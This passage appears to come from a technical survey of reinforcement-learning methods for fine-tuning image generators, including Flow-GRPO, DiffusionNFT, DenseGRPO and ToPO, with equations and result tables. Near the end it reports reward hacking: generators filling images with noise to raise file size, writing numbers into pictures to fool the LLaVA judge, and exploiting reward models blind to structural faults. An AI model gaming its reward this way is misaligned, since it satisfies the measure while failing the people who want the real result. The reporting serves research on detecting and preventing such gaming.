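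Here z is fresh Gaussian noise, σ_t sets its strength, and ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v_θ is the model's estimate of the noise already in the picture. Substituting x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, and v = ε − x_0 for v_θ, gives ε. The corrected step therefore removes a little more of the old noise than the ordinary step does and replaces it with new noise. When σ_t = 0, the two steps are the same.

If each image had only one value, and that value were 0 in every training image, x_t would be t · ε, with a standard deviation of t. A step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 should then reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.4. With σ_t = 0.7, adding noise gives 0.457 without the correction and 0.415 with it. Smaller steps remove most of the remaining error. For example, a corrected step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.48 gives 0.4805. In the limit of very small steps, x_t has the same distribution at every noise level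 as it would without the added noise, although individual trajectories differ.

Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation of σ_t · √Δ. The program can compute its probability density, and DDPO's machinery works again. The KL penalty for a step also becomes simple, because it depends only on the squared gap between the two models' velocities:

penalty = (Δ/2) · [1/σ_t + σ_t · (1 − t)/(2t)]² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

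Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a · √(t/(1 − t)), which adds the most noise early in sampling, before the image's composition is settled. They use a = 0.7. With a = 0.1, rewards rose slowly because there was too little exploration, and values above 0.7 brought no further gain.

### Scoring each picture against its group

For each prompt, the current model makes G pictures and the reward function scores them. The advantage of picture i is

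A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four pictures have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is about 0.224. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then uses DDPO's clipped objective, and every step of a picture's trajectory gets that picture's advantage. (Later methods give each step its own reward.)

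Unlike DDPO's running average, the group's average comes only from pictures the current model has just made, so it doesn't matter how rarely a prompt comes up. However, every prompt needs many pictures. Flow-GRPO generates 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts per round, or 1,152 in total.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large the differences between rewards were. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 give the same four advantages as rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, even though gaps as small as 0.001 may only be error in the reward model. One response is to use each image's win rate against the others in its group as its reward.

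*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this kind of training relates to ReFL. Suppose the pictures in a group share the same x_t, then separate at the next step because each gets its own random z. The update averages these z's, weighted by the pictures' advantages, and moves the model's step in the resulting direction. On average, the reward rises in that direction. The method therefore uses sampled pictures to estimate the direction that ReFL computes from the reward model's gradient. The estimate is noisier, but it needs no gradient through the reward model or the later steps, so the method works early in sampling and with any reward.

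Flow-GRPO uses only 10 denoising steps for its training images, compared with 40 for the final ones. The training images are rougher but good enough to compare with one another. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

### Results with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, each with its own reward. For object composition, the reward followed GenEval's rules but gave partial credit, so a picture with three cups instead of four scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for counting. For text rendering, the reward decreased with the number of character edits needed to turn the text in the picture into the requested text. For human preference, the reward was PickScore.

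On test prompts, the original model scored 0.63 for composition, 0.59 for text and 21.72 on PickScore. The last two columns of the table show image quality (DeQA) and ImageReward on the DrawBench prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object composition | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object composition | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
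| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty barely reduced performance on the tasks, though it made training take longer. Without it, image quality dropped sharply on the composition and text tasks, where the rewards don't measure how good a picture looks. The model could then satisfy an object counter with ugly pictures, and it did. PickScore does reflect how a picture looks, and when it was the reward, quality held up without the penalty. But the pictures became less varied, with different starting noise leading to nearly identical results.

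Training on PickScore also lowered the model's GenEval score, from 0.63 to 0.54, when Zheng and colleagues tested the released models. This fits the earlier finding that PickScore tends to reward beauty more than accuracy to the prompt.

### What DanceGRPO changes

DanceGRPO uses the same correction and the same group comparison, but makes several other choices:

- All 12 pictures for a prompt start from the same noise x_T, so their rewards differ only because of the noise added along the way. With different starting noise, training on video became unstable and led to reward hacking.
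- Each update trains on a random 60% of the steps.
- The noise level is constant, at 0.3.
- There is no KL penalty, because leaving it out made little difference in the team's tests.
- With several reward models, the program computes the advantages for each one separately and adds them up. A score with a wide range then can't drown out one with a narrow range.

The last choice mattered for FLUX.1-dev:

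| Training reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPSv2.1 alone produced pictures with an unnatural, "oily" look that also matched their prompts less well. Adding CLIP score to the training corrected both faults, with a smaller gain in HPSv2.1. Artists who compared pictures for 240 prompts preferred the trained FLUX to the original.

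Xue and colleagues trained DanceGRPO on more than 10,000 prompts, far more than DDPO had used. Training always diverged when they applied DDPO's objective to a flow-matching model with noise added to its sampling, so the random sampler alone doesn't explain DanceGRPO's success. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO and 0.357 for ReFL, which works only with differentiable rewards.

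The team also tried training on only part of the trajectory. The first 30% of the steps contributed the most, as one would expect if they determine the image's composition, but training on those steps alone worked less well than training on all of them.

### What MixGRPO changes

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MixGRPO*, add noise to only four of the 25 steps and train only on those. This window of four steps starts at the noisy end and moves one step towards the finished picture every 25 training iterations, so the model works on composition first and detail later. Since the pictures in a group also share their starting noise, any difference in their rewards must come from the noise added inside the window.

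The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, which started at 0.313 on HPSv2.1 and 1.09 on ImageReward.

| Method | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 14 | 291 | 0.356 | 1.44 |
| DanceGRPO | 4 | 150 | 0.334 | 1.34 |
| MixGRPO | 4 | 149 | 0.369 | 1.65 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 4 | 83 | 0.357 | 1.62 |

Restricting DanceGRPO to four steps saved the same amount of time but lowered its scores, so the gain comes from which steps receive noise as well as from training on fewer steps. MixGRPO-Flash uses a faster solver for the noise-free steps after the window. The version shown keeps the window on the earliest steps and still beats DanceGRPO on both scores.

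The main experiment trained on several reward models at once, so these scores partly measure success on the training targets. In a separate run that trained only on HPSv2.1, MixGRPO raised ImageReward to 1.40 and DanceGRPO raised it to 1.14. But both lowered the CLIP score from 0.388, MixGRPO to 0.372 and DanceGRPO to 0.349. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking can still appear late in training and attribute it to the reward models.

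### Training with noise and generating without it

Users of a finished model normally run it without added noise, because that is faster and gives cleaner pictures. With the original model, sampling with or without added noise produces the same distribution of pictures, apart from errors due to large steps. After training, the two distributions can differ. The correction relies on the velocity matching the distribution of noisy pictures at every noise level, but the reward depends only on the finished picture, so training doesn't ensure that the velocity still matches at intermediate levels.

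*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* studies the resulting gap in reward. In simple models with one value and a known best solution, the gap shrinks towards zero as the denoising process gets longer. For real networks, the paper proves only an upper limit on the gap, which grows with the square of the noise level when the noise is high.

Its experiments with DDPO suggest that most of the improvement remains when the trained model generates images without noise. The original model had an ImageReward score of 0.32. After training on ImageReward with 1.2 times the standard noise, it scored 1.03 with noise and 0.92 without it, so about 85% of the gain carried over. In the same test with PickScore as the reward, the score rose from 20.69 to 21.33 with noise and 21.17 without it, or about 75% of the gain. Training on ImageReward with 1.5 times the standard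 noise gave a noise-free score of only 0.77. More noise helps exploration up to a point, after which the pictures being scored by the reward model get worse.

Some of the noise can also end up in the final pictures. Xue and colleagues found that training at noise levels above 0.3 sometimes made their models produce noisy images, even though no noise was added during evaluation. The one-value example shows one way that training pictures can keep excess noise. With a large step, the standard deviation was 0.415 instead of 0.4. MixGRPO reduces this excess noise with a different update rule, coefficients-preserving sampling, which keeps the proportions of image and noise closer to those the model was trained on. This change raised ImageReward slightly, from 1.63 to 1.65.

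*Neighbor GRPO* argues that adding noise also makes credit assignment inefficient and rules out the advanced solvers that need fewer steps. Its method keeps the noise-free path and changes how training compares the pictures.

### DiffusionNFT: adding noise to the finished pictures

DiffusionNFT, short for diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning, avoids the problem by ignoring how the model made its pictures. Each round works as follows:

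1. The model makes a group of pictures for each prompt with any sampler, and the program keeps only the finished pictures and their rewards.
2. The program turns each reward into a number r between 0 (bad) and 1 (good).
3. It adds random noise to each picture, as in ordinary flow-matching training.
4. It trains the model's velocity towards the good pictures and away from the bad ones.

The formula for the second step is

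r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip((reward − mean of the group) / Z, −1, 1)

where Z can be the standard deviation of all rewards, not just the group's. With Z = 0.3, the earlier rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Unlike the group's own standard deviation, a shared Z doesn't inflate tiny differences within one group.

Write v for the correct velocity, ε − x_0, v_old for the prediction of the model that made the pictures, and v_θ for that of the model in training. The loss is

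L = r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

with v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_θ

If β = 1, v⁺ is v_θ, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of v_old. Training moves v_θ towards the correct velocity for a good picture. For a bad picture, it moves v⁻ towards the correct velocity instead, which pushes v_θ the opposite way.

Suppose v_old is 1 and v is 1.4. If r = 1, the loss is lowest at v_θ = 1.4. If r = 0, it is lowest at 0.6, and if r = 0.5, it is lowest at 1, so an average picture changes nothing. In general, the lowest point for one picture is

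v_θ = v_old + (2r − 1) · (v − v_old) / β

The factor 2r − 1 ranges from −1 to 1 and acts as an advantage. Many images could have produced the same x_t, so the network learns the average of their effects. A smaller β makes the change larger. Zheng and colleagues found values near 1 stable and sometimes used 0.1 for faster progress.

The loss compares a predicted velocity with a known one, as ordinary training does, so it doesn't use the probability of each sampling step. The program therefore doesn't need to store trajectories, add noise during sampling or compute importance weights. The same r still applies at every noise level, because r is computed from the finished image.

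Like Diffusion-DPO, DiffusionNFT adds noise to finished pictures, but it uses the model's own recent output and limits the push away from bad pictures. Its loss for a bad picture is lowest at a fixed distance from the old model's prediction and rises beyond that point, whereas Diffusion-DPO's loss can keep falling as the error on the rejected picture grows.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the second half of the loss, which learns from bad pictures, rewards collapsed almost at once, although training on good answers alone works reasonably well for language models. Stability also depends on how quickly the weights of the model that makes the pictures are updated toward those of the model in training. Copying the new weights after every round gave fast early progress and then instability, while very slow updates made training impractically slow. So the team starts with fast updates and slows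 them down later.

### Speed and quality against Flow-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, starting both without classifier-free guidance. The table shows each model's score on its own training reward.

| Training reward | Original | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.97 after 4,000 iterations | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Text rendering | 0.12 | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
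| PickScore | 20.51 | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

DiffusionNFT's final scores are close to Flow-GRPO's, so its main advantage is speed. It was 3 to 25 times as fast, measured in hours of training. It raised the original model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98, but switching on guidance raises that score to 0.63 without any training. The trained model no longer needs guidance, which halves the number of network passes per image.

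Training on a single reward again had side effects. DiffusionNFT's PickScore model scored only 0.53 on GenEval, about the same as Flow-GRPO's. DiffusionNFT therefore also trained one model on five rewards in stages, first PickScore, CLIP score and HPSv2.1, then object composition and text rendering. After about 1,700 iterations, this model scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore. It scored 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not used in training, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance. All these scores are automatic, and several of the reward models were trained on similar data, so ImageReward is only a partly independent check.

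A comparison by the MixGRPO team gives DiffusionNFT a smaller lead. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward together:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.331 | 0.232 | 1.46 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.313 | 0.235 | 1.49 |
| MixGRPO | 0.342 | 0.236 | 1.49 |

DiffusionNFT scores higher than Flow-GRPO on two of three measures and lower on the third. Each method does best in its own team's tests, perhaps because that team knows best how to tune it. Other teams have still adopted DiffusionNFT. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators that learn an average velocity over a stretch of the path, and Arena used it in its 2026 training run.

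## DenseGRPO: dividing the credit among denoising steps

Flow-GRPO compares each finished picture with the others in its group and assigns the resulting advantage to every denoising step. Suppose the model is generating a picture of a violinist. The early steps of one trajectory lay out an excellent composition, but a late step draws a hand with six fingers, and the picture scores below its group's average. Training then makes every step of that trajectory less likely, including those that got the composition right.

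*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) shows two trajectories for one prompt that both end with a reward of about 0.90. One dips early and recovers, while the other drops sharply a little later. Flow-GRPO would treat the two almost identically, although they went wrong at different steps.

### Finishing the picture from every step

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, a method from January 2026, credit each step with the change it makes to the picture that would result. From every noisy picture x_t, the program finishes the image with the ordinary noise-free sampler and scores it. Call that score R_t. The credit for the step from x_t to x_(t−1) is

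ΔR_t = R_(t−1) − R_t

Suppose a trajectory has three steps. Finishing the picture directly from the starting noise gives a score of 0.1, finishing it after the first step gives 0.5, and finishing it after the second gives 0.55. The final picture scores 0.8. Each step's credit is the change in score from the previous step, so the three credits are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.25. They add up to 0.7, the final score minus the score from the starting noise, so no step gets credit for starting noise that happened to be good.

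The noise-free sampler always produces the same picture from the same x_t. If a step added no noise, running the sampler from before or after that step would give the same picture (provided it uses the same remaining steps), so the step's credit would be zero. A credit of 0.4 therefore means that the noise added at that step led to a better picture than adding none would have.

The program then compares each credit with those of the other pictures in the group at the same step:

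A_t = (ΔR_t − mean of the group at step t) / standard deviation of the group at step t

The rest of the training is the same as in Flow-GRPO. In the violinist example, the early steps can now get a positive advantage, while the step that spoiled the hand can get a negative one.

### How much noise each step can take

Deng and colleagues found a problem with Flow-GRPO's sampler when they plotted the credits for several ten-step trajectories at the usual noise setting, a = 0.7. At the second-to-last step every credit was negative, so the noise drawn there always made the picture worse than no noise would have. The group comparison still gives the least harmful draws a positive advantage, and training moves the model towards them. Lowering a to 0.5 balanced positive and negative credits better but reduced variety, while raising it to 0.8 increased variety at the first step but worsened the imbalance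 near the end.

DenseGRPO therefore sets the noise separately for each step before training begins. It generates a batch of trajectories and counts the positive and negative credits at every step. If the two counts differ by less than 2, it raises that step's noise level by 0.01; otherwise it lowers the level by 0.01. It repeats this many times and then keeps the levels fixed. This aims to give each step as much noise as possible before most draws do harm.

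### Higher rewards, slightly worse pictures

Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Flow-GRPO's three tasks with the same settings. The original model scores 4.07 on DeQA, which measures image quality, and 0.87 on ImageReward.

| Training reward | Method | Score on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object composition | Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Object composition | DenseGRPO | 0.97 | 3.83 | 1.02 |
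| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text rendering | DenseGRPO | 0.95 | 4.02 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | DenseGRPO | 24.64 | 4.06 | 1.41 |

On PickScore, DenseGRPO raised the original model's score by 2.92, much more than Flow-GRPO's 1.59. Flow-GRPO had left little room for improvement on the other two tasks. DeQA is lower with DenseGRPO on all three tasks, and Deng and colleagues suggest this is because a more precise signal also makes it easier for the model to overfit to the reward. These are all automatic scores, so they don't show whether people would prefer DenseGRPO's pictures.

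In an ablation with the uniform noise setting of 0.7, DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore, so the step credits help without the noise adjustment. Adding the adjustment improved the result further. Giving each step the score R_(t−1) itself, instead of the change in score, also beat Flow-GRPO. A simpler scheme called CoCA divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar their latents are. It reached 23.63, improving much less than DenseGRPO did.

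### Scoring pictures that nobody has judged

This method relies on a reward model's scores for unfinished pictures. PickScore learned from choices between finished pictures, and nobody has labelled half-denoised ones. Experiments for ReFL showed that ImageReward's scores for predicted clean images are a poor guide to the final picture until well into sampling.

Deng and colleagues tested how much this matters by finishing the pictures in one step, two steps, or all the remaining steps. One step gives the predicted clean image, which is often blurry. When DenseGRPO used scores from these images, it did worse than Flow-GRPO, so inaccurate credit for individual steps was worse than no such credit. More steps gave better results, even when each version had the same training time.

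The better scores take more computation. For a ten-step trajectory, finishing the picture from every stage takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 denoising steps, compared with 10 to generate it once. Twenty training steps took 11 GPU hours with one finishing step, 13 with two and 19 with all of them. Savani and colleagues, who developed the same kind of credit separately, found that five finishing steps gave good reward estimates. Estimates with one to three steps were noisy, and using six to ten brought almost no further benefit.

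Finishing the picture properly solves the problem of blur, but it doesn't show that the credits are right. Deng and colleagues checked them by comparing the scores along each trajectory with the final score. The differences were small, and the ranking of the pictures stayed the same at every step. But both sets of scores came from PickScore. A ranking fixed from the start also suggests that the starting noise causes most of the differences between pictures, which would leave little credit to divide among the steps.

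The credits are most doubtful for late steps. The pictures finished from just before and just after such a step can be nearly identical, so the credit is a small difference between two imperfect scores. PickScore agrees with people on only about 70% of ordinary pairs, whose pictures usually differ much more. One could test the credits directly by showing people the two finished pictures and asking whether the step helped.

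DenseGRPO's normalisation makes this worse because it scales every step's credits to the same spread. Suppose two pictures have credits of 0.4 and 0.2 at an early step and 0.02 and 0.01 at a late one. DenseGRPO gives both pairs advantages of 1 and −1, although the late difference may be only error. Savani and colleagues normalise all four credits together, which gives about 1.52 and 0.27 for the early step and −0.86 and −0.93 for the late one. The late step then has little influence on which picture training favours. Both its advantages are negative, but the shift is nearly the same for every picture, so it mainly adds noise to the update. In their ablation, normalising each step separately slowed training.

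With PickScore as the reward, DenseGRPO scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Without classifier-free guidance, both scored 0.60. DenseGRPO's clearer advantage was speed, even counting the time spent finishing pictures.

Another approach is to train a judge for the noisy pictures themselves. He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, describe step-aware preference optimisation (SPO) as training preference models that can judge both noisy and clean images. Latent reward models work in a similar way on the noisy latents, so there is no need to finish and decode a picture for every score. But these judges need labels for noisy pictures. If a developer adds noise to both pictures in a labelled pair and keeps the label, a picture that won for its well-drawn hands still counts as better when the noise has hidden the hands. He, Fu and colleagues consider such judges notoriously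 hard to train because the content of a noisy picture is ambiguous. Deng and colleagues object that the judges require extra training and have to be adapted to each new task.

Some evidence suggests that a judge of noisy states can help. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of GRPO methods that Euphonium, which uses such a judge's gradient to steer every sampling step, made training converge 1.66 times faster. That result is for video and combines the steering with a change to the training rewards.

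### Branches that share a beginning

Branching methods score only finished images. They measure what a step contributed by running the step several times from the same x_t and comparing the results.

TempFlow-GRPO runs the sampler without noise up to one chosen step, splits it into branches there by adding different noise to each, and finishes every branch without noise. Any difference between the branches' rewards must come from that step. The method repeats this at each step, with six branches from each of four starting noises, so the groups contain 24 pictures as in Flow-GRPO. He and colleagues measured the spread of PickScores over 200 prompts and found that it was largest for noise added in the first three steps and close to zero near the end.

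Yet Flow-GRPO's update gives more weight to the late steps. With equal step sizes and normalised advantages, it weights each step by √((1 − t)/t). The weight is 3 for a late step at t = 0.1 and one third for an early step at t = 0.9, a ninefold difference. TempFlow-GRPO cancels this difference by multiplying each step's loss by its noise level.

After 3,800 training steps, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.88. Most of the improvement seems to come from the weights, which alone raised Flow-GRPO's score at 1,200 steps from 0.82 to 0.92. He and colleagues estimate that branching added about five points and that comparing only pictures with the same starting noise added about two.

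*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) lets the branches split again, producing a tree. Suppose layout A leads to two pictures that score 0.9 and 0.5, and layout B to two that score 0.5 and 0.1. The group's average is 0.5, so Flow-GRPO would give both pictures that scored 0.5 an advantage of zero at every step. TreeGRPO passes the advantages back from the finished pictures to the earlier branches, averaging them wherever branches meet. If the branches are equally likely, the step that chose layout A gets about 0.71 and the step that chose layout B gets about −0.71. Layout A thus gets credit even though one of its pictures went wrong later. The last steps still get their own picture's advantage, which includes the effect of the layout.

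Sharing the early denoising steps also saves computation, because the sampler runs them only once. Ding and Ye report that training was 2.4 times as fast as with earlier GRPO methods.

*BranchGRPO* (2025) also builds a tree, splitting at chosen steps, with a setting that controls how different the new branches are. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), BranchGRPO splits recursively, whereas TempFlow-GRPO branches for only one step from each x_t it revisits. Liu and colleagues report that BranchGRPO improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%. Their survey's scores for DenseGRPO differ from those in the DenseGRPO paper, so its figures warrant some caution.

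### Credit for regions of the picture

The violinist's extra finger covers a small part of the picture, but the denoising step that produced it also changed the face, the violin and the background. Dividing credit among steps can't separate the credit for the finger from that for the other parts.

*SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit among patches of the latent. Flow-GRPO computes one probability ratio for each denoising step, so the clipping limit applies to all regions at once. SGA-Flow-GRPO computes a ratio for every patch, so one region can reach the limit while the others still contribute to the update.

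It then multiplies the picture's advantage by a credit between 0 and 1 for each patch, based on the size G of the reward's gradient at each location:

credit = sigmoid(−(G − median of G) / (MAD · τ))

MAD is the median distance of G from its median, and τ controls the contrast. Places with a small gradient get high credit because Yang and colleagues found that large gradients often fall on areas unrelated to the prompt. GenEval's score has no gradient, so the gradient comes from PickScore and ImageReward instead.

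The formula makes much of the map nearly binary, although Yang and colleagues present it as a smooth alternative to cutting objects out with a hard mask. At their best setting, τ = 0.1, any location at least one MAD from the median gets a credit within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, and by definition at least half of all locations are that far away. Averaging within patches smooths this only partly. The formula also gives almost no credit to a malformed hand if the hand has a large gradient because changing it would raise the score. In a low-scoring picture, the penalty would then fall mostly on everything except the hand.

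The method still learned quickly, reaching 0.95 on GenEval after 1,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800. In the ablation, most of the speed came from the separate ratios. The credit map hardly changed the speed but raised the final score somewhat.

*ToPO* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) adds regional credit to Diffusion-DPO, where the only signal is which of two pictures won. It adds the same noise to both pictures and measures the frozen reference model's error at every location. The raw weight for a location is the size of the difference between the two errors, so errors of 0.1 and 0.4 give a weight of 0.3. The weight shows where the pictures differ according to this measure, while the preference label determines which picture to favour. Repeating the measurement at four noise levels also gives each denoising step a weight.

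Two pictures for one prompt differ almost everywhere, so ToPO also uses the attention maps that link words to regions. For "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest", the digits should count for more than the background. In a test on 300 cases, words for colour, shape and texture got 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words. Words for number and position got slightly less weight than comparable words, though these differences could be due to chance.

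In a blind study with 16 people, ToPO's version of Stable Diffusion XL won 63.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO's, with ties allowed. Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 help to show how much of the improvement comes from the placement of the weights:

| Model | ImageReward | GenEval average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fine-tuned on winners | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.25 | 0.459 |
| ToPO with equal weights | 0.77 | 0.471 |
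| ToPO with shuffled weights | 0.74 | 0.493 |
| ToPO | 0.81 | 0.509 |

On ImageReward, ToPO keeps most of its lead over Diffusion-DPO even with equal weights. Diffusion-DPO is also a weak baseline, because in separate runs from the same starting model as ToPO, it again ended at 0.25, far below its starting score. The weights matter more on GenEval, but randomly shuffled weights also beat equal weights there. Each ToPO variant had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

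## Experiments on reward hacking in image generators

DenseGRPO produced higher rewards but slightly worse pictures. Black and colleagues had reported much worse damage in 2023, when they trained Stable Diffusion with DDPO for too long. When they rewarded large file sizes, the model eventually stopped producing anything recognisable and filled the frame with fine noise, which JPEG compresses badly. The reward measured file size accurately but didn't depend on whether the image showed anything.

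In another test, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the vision-language model LLaVA supplied the reward. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which LLaVA accepted as six turtles. This is a typographic attack, in which text inside a picture misleads the model that evaluates it. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily than realistic scenes, which may also explain part of the drift towards cartoons in DDPO's other experiments.

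The damage was milder when Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and checked the pictures with the aesthetic predictor. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures. They knew of no general way to prevent such over-optimisation. They mentioned the KL penalty, but cited evidence that it may be no more effective than stopping training early. For their own examples, they looked through each model's saved versions and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated.

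### What each reward did to the pictures

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the faults that different rewards produce. Their generators were two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Janus-Pro isn't a diffusion model: it predicts a picture token by token, as a language model predicts text. The study therefore says little about denoising, but developers use the same kinds of reward for diffusion models. The team trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of these:

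- **HPSv2.**
- **GDino**, a reward based on the object detector Grounding DINO, which checks whether the requested objects are there.
- **ORM**, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- **HPSv2 and GDino together.**

Training mainly raised the scores most closely related to the reward. Using GDino or ORM as the reward improved prompt matching, while aesthetic and quality scores fell. HPSv2 did the opposite, and the smaller model's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore didn't rise consistently under any reward.

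The images showed matching faults. HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, with less accurate object placement. GDino and ORM led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle, which are easy for a detector to check but less varied and realistic. All the rewards also allowed structural errors, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

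Combining HPSv2 and GDino made the improvements steadier, but the colours were still too strong and the structural errors remained. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one had a visible structural fault and the other didn't. They counted how often each score was higher for the picture without the fault, with half a point for a tie.

| Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
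|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2's accuracy on these pairs is close to chance, and GDino usually doesn't distinguish between the two pictures. Adding their scores doesn't solve this, because two rewards can correct each other's errors only if at least one of them detects the fault. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the picture without the fault scored 0.280 on HPSv2 and the faulty one scored 0.299. GDino gave both 1.0, so the combined reward still favoured the faulty picture.

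### A detector for structural faults

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its weights and asks whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

r = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

With probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", for example, the reward is 0.25.

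The team needed only about 200 labelled pictures because it used them to improve the question instead of training the network. In each round, a program finds pictures that the model misjudged, generates comments on what went wrong, and rewrites the question. It keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The first version was a single sentence, while an optimised version lists things to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. The 80% accuracy may be too high if the 202 test pairs include pictures from this tuning set, and the team doesn't report whether they do.

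Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. The table shows how GPT-4o scored the realism of the generated images on WISE, a test of whether generators can use general knowledge.

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | | 0.547 | |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
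| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The detector helped in every case, though it usually lowered the aesthetic score, a drop that Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. Even without the detector, the smaller model became more realistic than the original, so by this measure the structural faults didn't cancel out the benefits of training. Only the larger model lost realism, when the reward was HPSv2 or GDino.

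*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also reports results on EvalAlign, which measures how faithful pictures are to reality. The smaller model scored 0.764 before training, 0.757 after training on HPSv2, and 0.930 with the detector added. The judges in all these tests are models, so a comparison by people would be useful. Longer training might also find pictures that fool the detector, as DDPO found a way to fool LLaVA. (Arena's 2026 training run used hack detectors too.)

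### Preference mode collapse

A generator can also produce attractive pictures that all look alike. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) showed this with a diffusion model that makes portraits. After DDPO training, 1,000 portraits had an average aesthetic score of 5.58, compared with 5.11 for the original model's portraits, but they clustered around the original model's highest-scoring portrait. Barceló and colleagues attribute the clustering to changes in the early, noisy steps, which determine the face's overall structure. Their method adds noise to a finished picture only up to an intermediate level and trains the model from there, so much of the structure is already fixed.

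Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem preference mode collapse. Chen and colleagues presented this work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces:** A face-recognition network turns each portrait into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between portraits. Lower is better.
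- **Styles:** For each generated painting, a program finds the real painting closest in style. The score reflects how many different real paintings it finds, relative to the result for a set of real paintings.
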